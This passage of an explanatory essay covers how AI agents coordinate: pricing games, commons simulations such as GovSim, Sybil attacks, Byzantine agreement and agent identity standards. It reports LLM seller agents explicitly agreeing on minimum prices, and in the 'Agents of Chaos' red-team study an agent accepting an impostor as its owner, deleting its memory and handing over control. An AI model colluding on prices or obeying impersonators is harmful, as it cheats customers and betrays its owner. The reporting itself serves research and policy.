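| Tourist arrivals | 12 times |
| Business revenue | 4.62 times |
| Businesses making sales | 1.50 times |
| Revenue per active business | 3.07 times |
| Wages paid | 1.03 times, which could be chance |

In both towns, agents changed only about 0.3 per cent of the 3,981 prices on the menus. Wages fell from 90 per cent of revenue in the quiet town to 20 per cent in the busy one. Giving money directly to agents did not make it circulate either. Twenty randomly chosen agents received 5,000 rupees each and still held almost 97 per cent of it about 13 days later, whereas people typically spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

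In Hayek's account, others would have learned from a higher price that the town needed more cafés, and higher wages would have drawn workers to them. In the simulation, the demand showed up in the cafés' sales, but prices and wages did not pass that information on. This may be due as much to the simulation as to the agents, because menus had preset prices and agents used the tool for changing prices only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions per run. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would have been enough.

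### Sellers that stop competing

Agents can also coordinate too well, by keeping prices high. Suppose four sellers each pay £10 for the same item, and 100 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. If all four charge £15, each sells 25 items and makes a profit of £125 per round. A seller that drops to £14 takes every customer and makes £400, but the others may then cut their price to £10 and leave it with no profit in later rounds. Four rounds at £15 bring in £500, so a patient seller does better to keep its price at £15. With eight sellers, each would make only £62.50 per round at £15 and would need seven rounds to make more than £400.

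Anthropic ran a game of this kind with three to eight agents. All paid the same wholesale price, and each was supposed to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message privately, one wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without private messages, they matched one another's prices to the penny by using a public listings board.

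Matching prices alone do not prove collusion, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price if competition pushed prices down to cost. Experiments that measure how far prices stay above the competitive level give stronger evidence. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such measurements for agents that could not talk to one another.

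| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |

Collusion weakened when there were four or more sellers, consistent with the arithmetic above, and when the agents had different goals or information. It persisted between models of different sizes because the smaller model followed the larger one's prices. Anthropic's larger groups may have sustained collusion better because some could talk and all ran on Claude.

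How a company sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, a market in which most ordinary pricing programs end up charging close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of their rivals' prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and set a range of prices for 25 rounds at a time lowered their prices towards cost when they competed with each other. The wording of the prompt can also change prices. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), two prompts that did not tell agents to collude both led to high prices, but prices were lower with the prompt that mentioned that a lower price can increase sales.

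### What counts as an agreement?

US competition law has trouble with this because the Sherman Act, its main law against cartels, prohibits a "contract", "combination" or "conspiracy". Hovenkamp explains in *Algorithmic Price Fixing* that each of these words requires an agreement between independent parties. A lawyer in Goodwin's *Could AI Agents Upend Antitrust?* gives the example of a petrol station owner, who may copy the price across the street but may not phone the rival to ask whether it will stick to that price.

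Anthropic's agents with a private channel acted like competitors who phone each other to agree on prices. A company probably cannot escape blame for such an agreement by saying that its software made it, and Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* warns that using autonomous pricing agents does not protect companies from criminal liability. The agents with only a public board acted like competitors who watch each other's posted prices. Their customers might pay just as much, but a prosecutor would have no agreement to find. Schwartz (2026) argues that very simple programs that automatically copy competitors' prices can collude by accident, and that even an expanded antitrust law would not cover this.

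Competitors' pricing is easier to challenge in court when they share software and data than when each runs its own agent on public prices. *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a federal appeals court allowed guests of casino hotels in Atlantic City to pursue a claim over a pricing program called Rainmaker. The guests allege that the hotels fed private data on rates and occupancy into the program and followed its recommendations about 90 per cent of the time. California has banned the use of a "common pricing algorithm" to fix prices since January 2026, but according to Cooley's *Navigating Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Software* (2026), the ban applies when the algorithm is part of an agreement.

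Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that existing law can already be applied to pricing algorithms that collude without communicating, because they have made a tacit agreement. On this view, a court could order companies to stop using such algorithms and would not have to set prices itself or hide public ones. Such an order would be workable, unlike one telling sellers to ignore their competitors' prices.

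The court would still need to know which algorithms to forbid. To find out, an authority would have to run each agent in a simulated market, against copies of itself and other kinds of seller, and measure the prices. Bichler and colleagues' results suggest that reading the agent's prompt would not be enough, because the same model can compete or keep prices high depending on the information it receives and how often it acts.

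## Can agents and people share a limited resource without a ruler?

Customers pay more when rival sellers all hold back from competing, but restraint can also protect a shared resource, as when fishing crews all limit their catch so that they can keep fishing. Fish stocks, pastures, irrigation canals and shared computers are all commons, which means that many people draw on them and whatever one person takes is gone for the others.

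Suppose five boats share a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. At the end of each month the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each boat catches 10 tons a month, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the boats can keep fishing at this rate indefinitely.

Now suppose one boat catches 11 tons. Only 49 tons remain, and they grow to 98. To refill the lake, the boats must catch 48 tons the next month instead of 50, and if they share the cut equally, each gives up 0.4 tons. The boat that took extra still comes out 0.6 tons ahead, although the five boats together lose a ton. Every boat has the same incentive. If all five catch 11 tons, each gains 1 ton and must then give up 2 to refill the lake. If they keep catching 11 tons, the lake holds 90 tons at the start of the second month, 70 at the start of the third and 30 at the start of the fourth, and then it is empty. Each boat will have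 caught 39 tons, when it could have caught 120 in a year.

### A ruler or a fence

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made this problem famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), where he proposed coercion that people had agreed on among themselves. Ten years later he saw only two solutions, private enterprise or socialism, and wrote that people in a crowded world must answer to a "Leviathan", Thomas Hobbes's name for an all-powerful ruler.

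In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) argued that both remedies can fail. Suppose two herders share a meadow. Each earns 10 if both limit their animals and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Whatever the other herder does, overgrazing earns 1 more than restraint. A ruler who fines every overgrazer 2 removes the temptation. But if the ruler's inspectors judge wrongly three times in ten, a herder can expect to pay 1.4 in fines for overgrazing and 0.6 for restraint. The difference of 0.8 is less than the 1 gained by overgrazing, so both still overgraze, and each ends up with −1.4 instead of the 0 they would get without a ruler. The fine works only if the inspectors are right more than three quarters of the time.

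Private ownership also has problems. Rain may fall on one half of the meadow this year and the other half next year, so dividing it with a fence can leave each herder short of grass in turn. Other resources, such as fish, can't be fenced in at all.

Ostrom also collected cases of people who had managed without either remedy. About 100 fishers work off Alanya, in Turkey, where crews fought over the best spots in the early 1970s. Members of the local cooperative then spent more than ten years working out a rota. Each September the fishers draw lots for a list of named spots, and every boat moves one spot east each day until January, then one spot west each day until May. Crews reliably show up for their turn at a good spot, so they catch anyone who has taken it. An official would probably have needed long experience of fishing there to draw up the list. But Ostrom called the arrangement fragile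 because it does not limit how many boats can join.

### The irrigators of Valencia

One of Ostrom's most detailed cases is the farmland around Valencia, in eastern Spain, where rain is scarce and farmers have shared canals for at least 550 years. Eighty-four farmers met in a monastery in 1435 to decide who had a right to water from two canals, how to share it in bad years and what to fine people who broke the rules.

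When water is low, as it usually is, the farms along a channel take turns, starting at the top. Each farmer can take as much water as the crops need but must not waste any. A farmer who isn't ready when the water arrives has to wait for the next round. In a severe drought, the crops in most need come first. The farmers on each canal elect an official called a syndic, who must farm land on that canal and who appoints ditch-riders to patrol it. Every Thursday the syndics hold a court outside the cathedral. There are no lawyers, and the syndics decide each case on the spot, without the syndic of the canal concerned.

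Records of fines survive from Castellón, another district with similar rules. They list 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486, and farmers rather than guards had brought roughly a third of the cases. Ostrom estimated that some 1,000 households each had about 25 chances a year to steal water. The records show about 200 thefts for those 25,000 chances, or less than 1 per cent. Even if the guards missed three of every four thefts, the rate would be about 3 per cent.

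From cases like this, Ostrom drew eight design principles.

| Principle | In and around Valencia |
|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends | The right to water belongs to particular plots of land |
| Rules suit local conditions, and users contribute to the upkeep | Farms take turns, and those that get more water pay more |
| Most users can help to change the rules | Farmers meet to revise rules and elect officials |
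| Monitors are users or answer to them | Farmers watch one another, the ditch-riders and the syndic |
| Penalties start small and rise with the offence | Fines varied but were a few pennies at most |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | The court sits every week |
| Governments let users make their own rules | Each canal has its own regulations |
| Large systems consist of smaller ones | Each canal runs itself, and the syndics coordinate all seven |

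The long-lasting systems are weak evidence for Ostrom's list of principles, since she wrote it to summarise what they had in common. The systems that failed are better evidence. None of those she studied met more than three of the principles, and two overcrowded Turkish fisheries met none. But the sample was small, and the largest system in it had about 15,000 users. Ostrom called the list speculative and would not say that every principle was necessary.

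### Why a small fine can be enough

A fine of a few pennies cannot have outweighed the value of watering a dry field. Ostrom argued that most farmers would follow the rules as long as the others did, because nobody wanted to be the only one limiting their water use. They therefore needed to know what the others were doing. The rota made this easy, since the next farmer in line was already standing by the canal, waiting for a turn.

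In Ostrom's view, a small fine reassures the person who pays it, because it is a sign that other cheats will get caught too. If a farmer who usually follows the rules breaks one in desperation, a heavy fine might turn them against the whole arrangement. She thought that penalties should rise for people who keep offending, and in some Japanese villages they went as far as banishment.

Farmers in Valencia can see whether a ditch-rider is fair, complain about him at the Thursday court and elect a different syndic next time. Under surveillance, they would learn nothing about the watcher and perhaps little about one another.

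Monitors who live among the users can also find out that a rule is bad, while an inspector unfamiliar with the users' work would see only violations. In the Japanese village of Hirano, a patrolman once found thirty people, including some heads of leading households, cutting poles on the common land before the permitted day. They needed the poles to hold up their vegetables and thought the headman had set the date too late. They still had to pay a penalty, but they gave money to the village school instead of the usual rice wine.

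### Agents on the lake

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) had groups of five agents fish the lake described above in a simulation called GovSim. Each month the agents chose their catches privately, then saw what everyone had caught and talked about it. If the stock fell below 5 tons, the fish died out. Two other versions applied the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

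The researchers tested 15 models. Groups running on GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 47 per cent and GPT-4 Turbo at 40 per cent. Most of the other models never lasted the year, and many used up the resource in the first month. When agents couldn't talk to each other, the more successful models overused the resource by 22 per cent more. When a newcomer that cared only about its own profit joined four experienced GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

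The resource also lasted four months longer on average when agents had an extra sentence in memory warning that it would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues connect this to the moral question "What if everybody does that?" But the sentence also gave agents the most they could safely take, and knowing that number may have helped them more than the moral reasoning did.

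*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harder version of GovSim. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and dropped out for good if its catch and savings fell short. In some runs, the agents could write laws as short computer programs, which took effect if a majority voted for them. A law could limit catches, move savings between agents or exile a member.

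When the lake was healthy, the five agents needed 35 units a round and could safely catch 50. Even so, they all got through the 12 rounds without starving in only 21 of 40 runs with no laws and 30 of 40 runs with laws. Rehm made enough comparisons that this difference could be due to chance. Stronger models won't necessarily do better. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites experiments in which better reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and capable models failed even when coordinating had no downside.

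Rehm then shrank the lake until the safe catch was 28 units, enough for four agents but not five. Every run without laws failed, and only 1 run in 40 with laws succeeded. Agents often proposed exiling someone but rarely passed such a law if a preview showed who would be exiled. When Rehm put the same law to a vote in different forms, it passed 8 per cent of the time if the preview named someone who would leave at once, and 55 per cent if the removal would come later.

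The agents did better when they started with a treasury of 100 units, enough to cover a shortfall of 7 units per round for the whole game. They succeeded in 11 of 40 runs, and in ten of those all five members stayed. Rehm also tested a ruler by letting one agent pass laws without a vote. With this ruler, the agents succeeded in 6 of 40 runs, a gain that could be due to chance. The result gives Hardin's later view little support, though it covers only one kind of ruler in one simulated lake.

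### Holding back at the same time

The content of agents' messages may matter as much as whether they communicate. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes an MIT Media Lab experiment in which six identical agents shared a fishery for 35 rounds, each trying to maximise its own catch. The lab compared two protocols, or sets of rules for exchanging messages. Under both, the agents quickly reduced the stock from about 2,500 fish to fewer than 200.

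Under the first protocol, agents told their neighbours what they had decided and why. The stock got stuck at 29. Under the second, called the Ripple Effect Protocol, agents also said how their behaviour would change if conditions changed. For example, an agent might say it would fish less if the others did too. Software beside each agent combined the statements from that agent's neighbours and used them to adjust the information the agent would use for its next decision. The stock recovered to 701, and the agents caught more fish, 4,480 compared with 3,454 under the first protocol.

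Most agents under the first protocol eventually cut back, but at different times. On the five-boat lake, if only 20 tons are left and every boat stays in harbour, the stock grows to 40 tons. If one boat goes out and takes 10, the stock only gets back to 20, and the other four have given up a month's fishing without increasing it. If agents know which others are ready to stop, they can stop at the same time.

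This evidence is promising but weak, because Chopra's group both designed the winning protocol and ran the test. The stock also rose and fell in cycles under that protocol, so the figure of 701 depends on when the count took place. The six agents were identical, so we can infer little from the result about an agent that promises restraint and then fishes anyway.

### A queue without turns

In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the shared resource was a computer system's limited capacity. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,000 requests per accepted job. Unlike overfishing a lake, overloading a queue today does not reduce its capacity tomorrow. But an agent that sends requests more often may still get in first, so each agent has a reason to send them faster.

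It was clear which agents in the experiment could use the queue, but five of Ostrom's other principles seem to have been missing. The agents had no rule suited to the system's capacity, such as a limit on requests, and no way to agree on one. Anthropic mentions no monitors, penalties or means of settling who should go first. The shared forum Anthropic suggests would give agents a place to make rules, but they would still need to check that everyone kept them. A rota like Valencia's could do much of this checking, because the agent next in line would notice if another took its turn.

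### Members that an operator can copy

Monitoring should be easier among agents than among farmers, because software can record every request in a log that all members can read. Agents can also propose a rule, test it and vote on it within minutes.

Membership is harder to control because one operator can run many agents. If a queue allows each agent one request a minute, an operator that starts 100 copies gets 100 requests a minute. Graduated penalties have a similar weakness. If a first offence brings a warning and a second brings a suspension, an operator that replaces its agent after every warning is never suspended. A farmer in Valencia could not start again this way, because the field stayed in place and the neighbours knew whose it was. Families also expected to pass their land on, so a farmer's bad reputation could affect the heirs too.

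*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for collections of knowledge that agents maintain together, acknowledges that penalties will not deter an agent that keeps no memory, or one whose operator ignores them. Penalties can still limit the damage, because an agent allowed only one change an hour does less harm, and a suspension alerts the operator that something is wrong. The proposal also gives newcomers little influence at first, so an operator that replaces a long-standing agent loses influence and has less reason to start again.

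Ostrom's communities also had strong norms about proper behaviour, but her principles do not explain how to create them. *Governance by Design* (2026) compares the principles with 16 functions it lists as necessary for a society of agents. The principles cover eight of these, none of which concerns how members come to share values. Agents may have values from their training, but a change in wording can override them. In one of Rehm's tests, a single sentence in the prompt could raise the share of agents voting for their own removal from 2.5 to 91 per cent. Whoever writes an agent's instructions may be able to undo a norm that the group relies on.

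Törnberg proposes placing obligations on the operator. His example is the time reviewers spend on scientific papers, which is a commons because every new paper uses some of it up. Operators would earn credits when their agents wrote adequate reviews and spend credits when their agents submitted papers. An operator with 100 agents would owe reviews for every paper they submitted, and replacing the agents would not cancel the debt. Törnberg warns that operators might trade favours or produce shallow reviews, so other reviewers would have to check the reviews. He has built the idea into MoltJournal, a journal he runs for research agents, but presents it as something to test rather than a proven remedy.

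Rights to the common land in Japanese villages similarly belonged to households, and in one village each household could send only one adult to cut winter fodder, however many people lived there. If a queue gave turns to operators in the same way, a company running 100 agents would get no more turns than a company running one, or a person with none. The group would still need proof that no operator had joined under more than one name.

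Operators also have less to lose than Ostrom's farmers did. A family in Valencia that lost its water could lose its crop, but a company that loses its place in one queue may be able to buy computing time elsewhere. Losing access will therefore worry operators most when they have no alternative. When they do have one, the group could ask each operator for a deposit and deduct fines from it.

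## How can strangers trust one another without a central registry or constant surveillance?

A queue that gives each operator one turn is fair only if no operator can join twice. Online, a new name is easy to create, so one party can pose as many operators. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack, after a 1973 book about a woman said to have sixteen personalities. The attacker gets extra turns and extra votes on the group's rules.

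In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur asked whether strangers could prevent one party from posing as many, with no authority to vouch for anyone. He assumed that they know one another only through messages, that every message arrives in good time, and that nobody can break standard encryption. These assumptions favour the defenders, so the problem is worse on a real network.

Two strangers can prove they are separate only by doing something that one of them could not do alone. For example, a member could send each name a different puzzle and allow a minute to solve it. The solver must find a number that, when a standard program scrambles it with a number the member chose, gives a result ending in a long row of zeros. The only way to find it is by trial and error. Each extra zero doubles the work, but checking an answer takes a single step.

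The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member to solve, so a company with 50 times that member's computing power can pass under 50 names. The system also has to test every name at the same time, or one computer could solve the puzzles one after another for any number of names.

Members could share the work of testing newcomers by accepting anyone whom enough existing members vouch for. But if ten members are enough, ten dishonest ones can vouch for any number of invented names. Even one cheat with a weak computer can get many names accepted if members run their tests at different times. With 1,000 honest members, for example, the cheat can present one name to the first ten, a second name to the next ten, and so on, until 100 names have been accepted.

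Douceur concluded that strangers can keep out false names only if they all have nearly equal resources, they all test every name at once, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of cheats in the whole system. He thought no large system could meet these conditions. Some systems that appear to have no authority rely on a hidden one. A system that recognises computers by their internet addresses, for example, depends on whoever hands out the addresses.

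A trusted authority must make sure that nobody gets two certificates, and *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gave no method for this. Ford and Strauss, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed giving out online names at parties, one to each person who turns up. If all the parties take place at the same time, nobody can attend two. This comes close to Douceur's conditions, since everyone has exactly one body and the test happens everywhere at once. An agent can't attend a party, but its operator can. A company could still get 100 names by sending 100 employees.

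### What a new name costs

Reputation deters cheating less when cheats can return under new names, and operators can do this by replacing their agents. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how much a group loses as a result.

In one model, players meet a random partner each round and can see everything that partner has done under their current name. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheater gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. When names are permanent, players can keep one another honest by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round. But if players can change names freely, a cheater can start again with a clean record.

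If everyone agreed to stop cooperating for good after a single offence, one malicious player, or one person who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for the whole group. A sturdier convention is for newcomers to accept that established players will sometimes cheat them.

Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round and newcomers replace them. Cheating earns a player one extra point now, but a cheater who returns as a newcomer under a new name loses 2 points whenever an established player cheats them. If established players cheat about 58 per cent of the newcomers they meet, changing names is no longer worthwhile, and the average score falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where mistakes sometimes happen.

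The loss is about 0.5 per cent if players stay for 100 rounds on average, but 11 per cent if they stay for five. Names that are easy to replace would therefore cause large losses if operators started a new agent for every task, unless the reputation belonged to the operator.

An entry fee can replace dues, so nobody has to mistreat newcomers. But a fee large enough to deter a rich company may keep out a student. A deposit is easier on honest members because they get it back, but someone has to decide who forfeits it.

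*SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) notes that a good record can also mislead, because false identities can behave well at first and attack later. A computer that stores a stranger's backups for a month and then deletes them does far more harm than the month's storage was worth. SybilGuard's defence uses social networks, because an attacker can invent any number of identities but has to persuade real people to connect with them.

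### Agreeing on a record when some members lie

Reputations, deposits and turns all require a record that looks the same to everyone. A single company keeping the record could alter it. Every member can keep a copy instead, but the copies have to match even when some members are faulty or lie.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) illustrates the difficulty with an army. A commander sends an order to two lieutenants, and one of the three may be a traitor. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the order. The lieutenants can tell each other what they heard, but nobody can prove what anyone said.

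Suppose the commander tells the first lieutenant to attack, and the second lieutenant says the order was to retreat. If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first must obey the order to attack. If the commander is the traitor and gave them different orders, the first lieutenant hears the same messages and so must still attack. By the same reasoning, the second lieutenant must retreat when the commander says to. A traitorous commander can therefore always make one loyal lieutenant attack and the other retreat.

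With a third lieutenant, the army can cope with one traitor. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander said, and each follows the majority of the three versions. If one lieutenant is lying, the two loyal ones each have two true versions and one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three versions, so they reach the same decision. In general, a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to cope with m liars, so a group of 100 can cope with 33.

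Signatures make the problem easier. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. If the commander signs both an order to attack and an order to retreat, the lieutenants can compare the two and see that the commander is a traitor. Loyal members can then agree no matter how many traitors there are, as long as they can tell when a message is missing. On the internet, a late message looks like a missing one, so practical systems usually keep the one-third limit even with signatures.

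These methods also need a fixed list of members. If 70 honest members keep a record and an attacker joins under 35 names, the attacker makes up a third of the group, which is already too many.

### Records without a list of members

A public blockchain is a shared record that anyone can help to keep without registering. Bitcoin, the first, bases influence on computing work instead of names. Computers race to solve a puzzle much like the one Douceur described, and the winner adds the next batch of entries and earns a payment. The others accept whichever version of the record has the most work behind it. An operator gains nothing by running one computer under 100 names, because it solves puzzles no faster. A participant with 50 times the computing power still has 50 times the influence, but has to pay for that power.

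Bitcoin's record is safe only while honest participants do most of the computing, so they have to keep spending money on it. Estimates of Bitcoin's electricity use have exceeded 100 terawatt-hours a year, about as much as the Netherlands uses. Bitcoin is also slow. A new batch of transactions appears about every ten minutes, and sellers often wait an hour before treating a large payment as final. Since 2022, Ethereum, another large blockchain, has given influence to people who lock up money, and they lose some of that money if they sign conflicting records. This uses very little electricity but gives the wealthiest participants the most influence.

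Groups whose members know one another can avoid these burdens. The nine companies at the loading dock could keep a list of members and sign their entries.

Agreeing on a record does not make it true. Lamport and colleagues pointed out that their method only ensures that everyone uses the same input, even if it comes from a broken radar. If a driver unloads 35 crates and enters 40, every copy will show 40. The companies would need a separate count to catch the mistake. A second agent running on the same model may not provide one, since it could misread the same smudged delivery note.

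### Do agents notice who is lying?

Anthropic tested whether agents can learn which of their sources is unreliable. An agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted sources. Each source described part of the situation, their reports overlapped, and one source lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a source might lie, so it had to notice the contradictions between reports.

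As lies became more frequent, agents running on Claude Mythos 5 still made the right decision about 85 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell to about 62 per cent for agents running on the weaker Sonnet models. Newer models generally did better.

The test was easier than an open network would be. The sources kept the same names, and three of the four were honest, so two truthful reports could expose a lie. If one operator secretly ran three of the sources, they could back up one another's lies and make the honest source look like the liar. The agent would also have no history to learn from if the liar could change names after every lie.

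Agents also make mistakes about who is speaking to them. In *Agents of Chaos*, 20 researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to mislead six agents that had email accounts and long-term memories. One researcher adopted the display name of an agent's owner. In an existing conversation, the agent noticed that the account was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private conversation, it accepted the impostor as its owner, deleted its own memory files and let the impostor take administrative control.

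In a similar test, a researcher emailed two other agents, posing as their owner and claiming that someone had stolen the owner's chat account. Both correctly refused to believe it, but they checked the story by messaging that same account, from which a thief would also have answered. They then treated each other's agreement as further evidence. They also rejected every other proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have regained their trust.

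Reputations can spread among agents too. One agent, unprompted, warned another that a researcher had sent them both the same suspicious request. The second agent promised to be more careful, but the researchers could not find this lesson in its memory files. In another case, an agent believed an impostor and sent a false accusation about someone to its whole mailing list.

These cases show that such failures can happen but not how often. The researchers let untrusted people contact the agents directly, which the software's security advice warns against. Several attempts to impersonate an owner failed before one succeeded.

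### Tying an agent to someone who can answer for it

On a single chat service, an agent can recognise its owner by a permanent account number. Agents that deal with strangers across many services need a form of identification that works everywhere. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking each agent to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its driver. The agent's identifier need not reveal its operator to everyone, just as a plate doesn't show other motorists the driver's name. It could also link an agent to any helpers it creates, and carry certificates stating which tools the agent can use or how closely people supervise it.

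Certificates are useful only if someone has checked the facts they certify. Chan and colleagues describe how TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checking. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than sites without it.

An identifier shows whose agent it is, and a signed delegation shows what the agent may do. Suppose a traveller signs a permission for a booking agent to spend up to £200 on a train to Edinburgh before Friday. The booking agent asks a second agent to reserve the seat and gives it a signed permission to spend up to £30 today. The railway can check both signatures, confirm that the second permission fits within the first, and refuse a request for £40. It needs the traveller's public key, but it doesn't need to watch the agents or ask the traveller about each step.

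A valid signature does not prove that an agent is doing what its principal wants. A fraudulent web page could trick the booking agent into using a genuine permission to buy the wrong ticket, though the loss could not exceed £200.

Companies have made more progress on connecting agents than on identifying them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find one another and hand over tasks. Each agent using A2A has a card that describes what it can do, which its operator can sign. In March 2026, AI Central's *Protocols in Production* reported that more than 150 organisations supported A2A, and described connection standards as "all but settled". By September, both protocols belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation.

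How to handle identity remains unsettled. *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not* (Trent, 2026) asks whose authority a database should check when a person's agent passes a request to a second agent, which then contacts the database. Even connection standards may be less settled than AI Central thought. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) described protocols for communication, payments and identity as still competing for adoption in December. Edwards runs an identity company, so he has an interest in the outcome.

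In October 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, which others can trace to whoever launched it. Its permissions should be narrow, temporary and easy to withdraw, and it should not be able to alter the log of its actions. NIST acknowledges that existing standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

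Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability* reports that Estonia plans to assign digital identities to AI agents and that China plans a single identity framework for all agents. It also describes x401, a protocol that lets an online service ask for proof of who authorised an agent.

### Proving one fact without revealing the rest

Giving each agent a single identity would make it harder for one agent to pose as many, but it would also make people easier to track. If someone's agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a lawyer and a job site, anyone who combines their logs can learn a lot about that person, which is surveillance if done in secret. Chan and colleagues warn that such surveillance could discourage whistleblowers and endanger people, and that criminals could use leaked logs to choose targets.

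Selective disclosure avoids some of this by letting a participant prove one fact and keep the rest private. Friedman and Resnick described a version for groups that allow each person only one name. Suppose Maria wants to join an online market. She writes a new name on a slip of paper, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name. An issuer checks that she has not already had a name for this market and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the slip. Maria then takes out the slip and shows it to the market.

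The market now knows that the new name belongs to a real person who has only one such name. The issuer knows that Maria has a name but not which one. On a computer, Maria uses what cryptographers call a blind signature. She disguises the new name by multiplying it by a secret random number, then removes the disguise after the issuer has signed.

An insurer could use the same method to certify delivery agents, with a signature it reserves for policies worth at least £1 million. A warehouse that sees the signature knows the agent has cover, but learns nothing about its operator or its other customers. However, if the operator stops paying, the insurer can't tell which certificate to cancel, so certificates would have to expire quickly, perhaps after a month.

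Others may still link Maria's records. If she uses her new name as soon as she gets it, the issuer can guess that it is hers, so she should wait a random length of time. The market can see everything she does under that name, and if she uses one name in many markets, those markets can combine their records. Her payment provider, or the company whose computers run her agent, may recognise her whatever name she uses. She could also get a second name by borrowing a friend's identity, though most people would be reluctant to lend theirs.

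The issuer is still a central registry of a kind, but it records only who has joined, not what they do. The drawback is that if Maria cheats, the market can ban her for good, but the issuer can't reveal who she is. Chan and colleagues suggest an alternative in which a trusted intermediary knows who is behind each agent and discloses it when there is good reason, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. A ban may be enough for a forum where people swap recipes, but an agent that handles other people's savings should have an operator whom its victims can find.

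### Harms that no single record shows

Some harms are invisible to anyone who sees only their own dealings. When Anthropic's pricing agents matched one another to the penny, each price would have looked normal by itself. Agents can together overload a queue even if none of them sends many requests. An agent could also divide a harmful task among several helpers so that each part looks innocent, or cheat a thousand customers out of £1 each.

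Some harms can be found without knowing who anyone is. An authority can compare posted prices without knowing the sellers' names, and whoever runs a queue can count requests. Chan and colleagues suggest that online services give agents a separate channel, which would make the agents' overall activity easier to measure. If a harmful message started spreading from agent to agent, the service could close that channel without cutting off people.

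Tracing a task split into parts, or many small thefts, is harder because an investigator has to link records from different places, which selective disclosure is designed to prevent. A reasonable compromise is to monitor totals constantly but link individual records only when the totals or a complaint give reason to. Someone independent of the investigator should approve each search, and the people concerned should be able to find out afterwards. That would keep the monitoring from becoming surveillance, but it would miss some frauds, because an operator who stole small enough amounts in enough markets might never give anyone reason to look.

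## Why does power gather again in groups without a leader?

Groups without central control keep creating jobs that they have to trust someone to do. A group that investigates fraud has to trust someone with its records, the loading dock needs someone to maintain its board, and Valencia's canals need syndics. Whoever does such a job for long enough may end up with more power than the others meant to give them.

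### Officials and friends

The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that a few people come to hold power in every large organisation, which he called the iron law of oligarchy. He drew mainly on Germany's Social Democrats, who were a hard case for his theory because they campaigned for democracy. Thousands of members cannot meet whenever a party has to plan a campaign or respond to a strike, so they choose people to act for them. These officials work full-time and learn to run meetings, budgets and newspapers. Ordinary members don't, so they find it hard to judge the officials' work or replace them, and most are glad that someone else is doing it. The officials also come to depend on their posts for a living.

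The tendency for power to gather again in a few hands has exceptions. In 1956 the sociologists Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman described an American printers' union in which two lasting parties competed for office and voters regularly replaced one with the other. The union had many officials, but it also had experienced rivals ready to replace them.

Some groups try to avoid the problem by having no officials. Jo Freeman, a founder of Chicago's first women's liberation group, argued in her early 1970s essay *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* that a group can choose only whether to have a formal structure, because an informal one will develop anyway. Suppose twenty people run a neighbourhood campaign without officers, and five of them are friends who have dinner together on Thursdays. By Friday's meeting, the five have already agreed on an answer to the main question.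 The other fifteen notice that decisions keep going the same way but may not know why. They can't vote the five out, because the five hold no office.

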